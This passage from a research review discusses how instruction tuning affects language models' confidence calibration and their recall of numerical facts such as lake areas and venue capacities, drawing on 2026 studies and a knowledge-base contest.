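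Moving the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised average confidence by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for those in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. But the researchers inserted all four options, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. For percentages and phrases, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may have contributed as well as the position.

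The bias seems to extend beyond numbers. On GSM8K, where every answer is a number, presenting the answer as the model's own raised average confidence by 10 to 20 points, depending on the measure. On MMLU questions without listed options, the increase was 8 to 20 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on ordinary MMLU, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

Putting the answer in the user's turn is an easy way to get a better confidence estimate. With this change, confidence expressed in phrases had a lower error than the base models' average, but percentages and P(True) still had higher errors. This step comes after the model has answered, so it can't stop the model from inventing a birth year.

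### When higher confidence improves calibration

Higher confidence is an improvement if the model was underconfident before. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. In all nine comparisons, tuning raised both answer probability and the confidence the models stated as a percentage, while accuracy changed much less consistently. Calibration based on answer probability got worse in all nine, but calibration based on stated confidence got better in six and worse in three.

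The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how this can happen. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the base model got 82% of the questions right but reported an average confidence of 49%. The tuned model had the same accuracy but reported 90% confidence, so tuning lowered ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. On MMLU, the base model got 64% right and reported an average confidence of 48%, while the tuned model got 68% right and reported 92%. Here tuning turned underconfidence into overconfidence and raised ECE from 0.17 to 0.24.

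This may also explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became worse calibrated. They asked how confident the model was in every option, most of which were wrong, so higher confidence usually made the error larger. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right.

In other tasks, instruction tuning does not always make answer probabilities worse calibrated. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort people's requests into categories, using an approximate measure of confidence in free-text answers. Of eight pairs of base and tuned models, five had a higher ECE after tuning and three had a lower one. Qwen2.5 7B's ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.07, although its answer probabilities became worse calibrated in all three tests by Proskurina and colleagues.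 So the effect depends on the model, the task and how researchers measure confidence.

There is some evidence that tuned models keep a useful internal signal of confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in base models' internal vectors that corresponds to confidence, and used it to steer the confidence that the tuned versions stated. This worked in all three model families. The paper suggests that tuned models may retain the signal but fail to express it accurately. Their output probabilities may be less informative. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in larger tuned models these probabilities are often close to 1, so they differ little between answers.

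### A contest to recall areas and capacities

If tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers, it could make some correct answers harder to obtain. Khalil and Mourad (2026) report such a loss in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, and it was largest for questions about numbers.

They entered a contest organised by AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically. Each system received a subject and a relation, such as a lake and its area, and had to return every correct answer. Systems could use models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but could not search for information or train the models further. Two of the six relations had numerical answers: the area of a place in square kilometres and the maximum number of spectators at a venue. A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value.

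Khalil and Mourad's best system used the base version of Gemma 3 27B and gave it sentences to complete instead of questions. For area, the prompt listed five sentences such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres" and ended with an unfinished sentence about the new subject. They compared it with a system built on the tuned version of the same model. That system used a chat prompt with instructions and six examples, and checked each candidate answer with a yes-or-no question.

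The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. For areas and capacities, they amount to the share of questions answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the gap between the tuned system's score and a perfect score the base system closed.

| Relation | Tuned, chat | Base, completion | Gain | Shortfall made up |
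|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 | 53% |
| Capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 | 19% |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 | 17% |
| Stock exchange | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 | 41% |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 | 9% |
| Bordering countries | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 | 22% |
| All questions | 0.568 | 0.684 | 0.116 | 27% |

The two numerical relations account for about 42% of the questions and 65% of the total gain. With about 100 questions for each relation, the margin of error for a difference is roughly 12 percentage points, so both gains are probably real. The gains for cities of death and stock exchanges are within their margins of error.

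It is less clear that the gains are large because the answers are numbers. The tuned system had little room to improve on borders and a lot on capacity. As a share of that room, the gain for capacity is about the same as for cities of death, and the gain for stock exchanges is more than twice as large. Area is the only numerical relation that stands out both in raw gain and as a share of the room to improve.

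### How much of the loss comes from tuning?

The gain of 0.116 is between two systems that differ in their prompts, their models and how they choose an answer. Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion system on the base and tuned versions of four models, changing only the weights. The base version scored 0.085 higher for both Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, 0.016 higher for Mistral Nemo, and no higher for Gemma 2 27B. So tuning explains most of the 0.116 for Gemma 3 27B, but some models lose little or nothing from tuning.

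In a smaller, more detailed test on the areas of 100 places, the researchers sampled each model 8 to 12 times per wording of the prompt. They recorded whether the most common answer was right and whether any sample contained the right answer.

| Model | Most common answer right: base | Most common answer right: tuned, plain prompt | Right answer in any sample: base | Right answer in any sample: tuned, chat |
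|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

Khalil and Mourad conclude from the results for Gemma 3 27B that the tuned model forgot facts, but tuning may only have made some right answers less likely to appear in a dozen samples. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 46% chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples, while one with a probability of 0.5% has a 6% chance. If tuning moved probability from less likely answers to the leading one, fewer right answers would appear.

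Concentrating probability on the leading answer would not change which answer leads, so it cannot explain why the most common answer was also wrong more often after tuning. In the Gemma 3 models, tuning must also have changed how the answers ranked, at least with these prompts.

Other research suggests that a fine-tuned model may still contain the facts it fails to state. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a base model answered correctly and its fine-tuned version got wrong. Most of the failures were answers in the wrong format or at the wrong length, and fewer simply named the wrong thing. Formatting is less likely to explain an incorrect figure for an area, because Khalil and Mourad extracted the number from each reply, but it could explain some of the replies that contained no usable number.

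Reasoning can also help a tuned model recall stored facts. In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) entered the same contest with a tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which they prompted to identify the place, recall the area, convert the units and then answer. It scored 0.77 for area on the test questions. On the validation questions, it scored 0.82 for area with these steps and 0.55 without them. The model had evidently stored many areas that it did not produce when asked directly. They did not test the model's base version, so the result does not show whether tuning caused this difficulty.

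*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* similarly reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base versions. So further training does not always reduce recall.

Every entrant had difficulty with venue capacity. Bui and colleagues scored 0.23 and report that their model often confused a venue with a larger one in the same city. Many venues also have more than one published capacity, and the contest used the highest. If a stadium has 40,000 seats but a total capacity of 42,500, a model that gives the number of seats is off by 5.9% and gets no credit. Some capacity errors are therefore probably neither guesses nor failures of recall.

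### Choosing a number by repeated sampling

For each area and capacity, Khalil and Mourad sampled the base model 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Treating each sampled number as a candidate *c*, they collected all the samples within 5% of it:

$$C(c) = \{v_i : |v_i - c| \leq 0.05\,c\}$$

The system's answer was the median of the largest such cluster. Suppose eight samples for a lake's area are 125, 900, 1,100, 1,230, 1,250, 1,250, 1,280 and 2,000. Only two match exactly, but four lie within 5% of 1,250, and their median is 1,250. The researchers matched the width of the clusters to the contest's margin of error, which avoids some of the problems of grouping numbers.

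For relations where the answer could be empty, the system also used agreement among samples to decide whether to answer. It gave a city of death only if the city appeared in at least 40% of 128 samples, and about a third of the examples in its prompt had the answer "none". The model sometimes named the same city repeatedly for a living person, so a separate check on whether the person was alive helped. With that check, the system made fairly good decisions about when to leave an answer empty.

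The rule for numbers has no such threshold and always takes the largest cluster, even one with only a few of the 64 samples. In the contest, answering this way never scores worse than leaving a blank, because every area and capacity question has an answer, and a wrong number and a blank both score zero.

The scores therefore do not show how the base model behaves when it has no fact to recall. If it were asked for the area of an invented lake, it would probably produce 64 numbers, and the system would choose one. The wide spread of the samples might show that the answer was a guess, but Khalil and Mourad did not test a threshold on numbers or use any invented places.

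The high score for area does show that the base model was recalling real information. A random guess between 1 square kilometre and 10 million square kilometres, with every order of magnitude equally likely, would fall within 5% of the right answer about 0.6% of the time. For capacities between 1,000 and 100,000, the figure is about 2%. Knowing the kind of place would improve these odds, but not nearly enough to produce a score of 0.82.

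### The trade-off for questions about numbers

Base models answered questions about numbers and times especially readily in the UnseenQA test. In the contest, tuning hurt Gemma 3's performance more on areas than on any other relation. Together, these results suggest that the numerical questions on which base models guess most may also be the ones on which tuning most reduces the knowledge a user can recover.

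This is an inference from two studies with different tasks, neither of which tested it. Zheng and colleagues counted how often older models failed to give an answer about invented people and future events. Khalil and Mourad counted correct answers about real places. An area is very different from a count of siblings, and the contest had no questions about dates, so it gives no evidence that tuning makes birth years harder to recall.

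If the trade-off is real, which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose an application asks about 100 real lakes and 100 invented ones. The base model always answers and gets 82 of the real lakes right. The tuned model gets 62 of the real lakes right and the other 38 wrong, but declines to answer about 80 of the invented ones. The scores for real lakes are close to the contest results, but the behaviour on invented lakes is hypothetical.

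The base model then gives 82 right answers and 118 wrong ones, and the tuned model gives 62 right and 58 wrong. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of *k* for a wrong one, the base model does better only if

$$82 - 118k > 62 - 58k$$

which means that *k* must be less than a third of a point. Requiring more agreement between the base model's samples might remove many of the answers about invented lakes while keeping most of the correct areas. To find out, researchers could give both versions of a model the same unfinished sentences about real and invented lakes. They could then raise the required agreement step by step and record how many correct areas each model loses for every invented one it stops giving.
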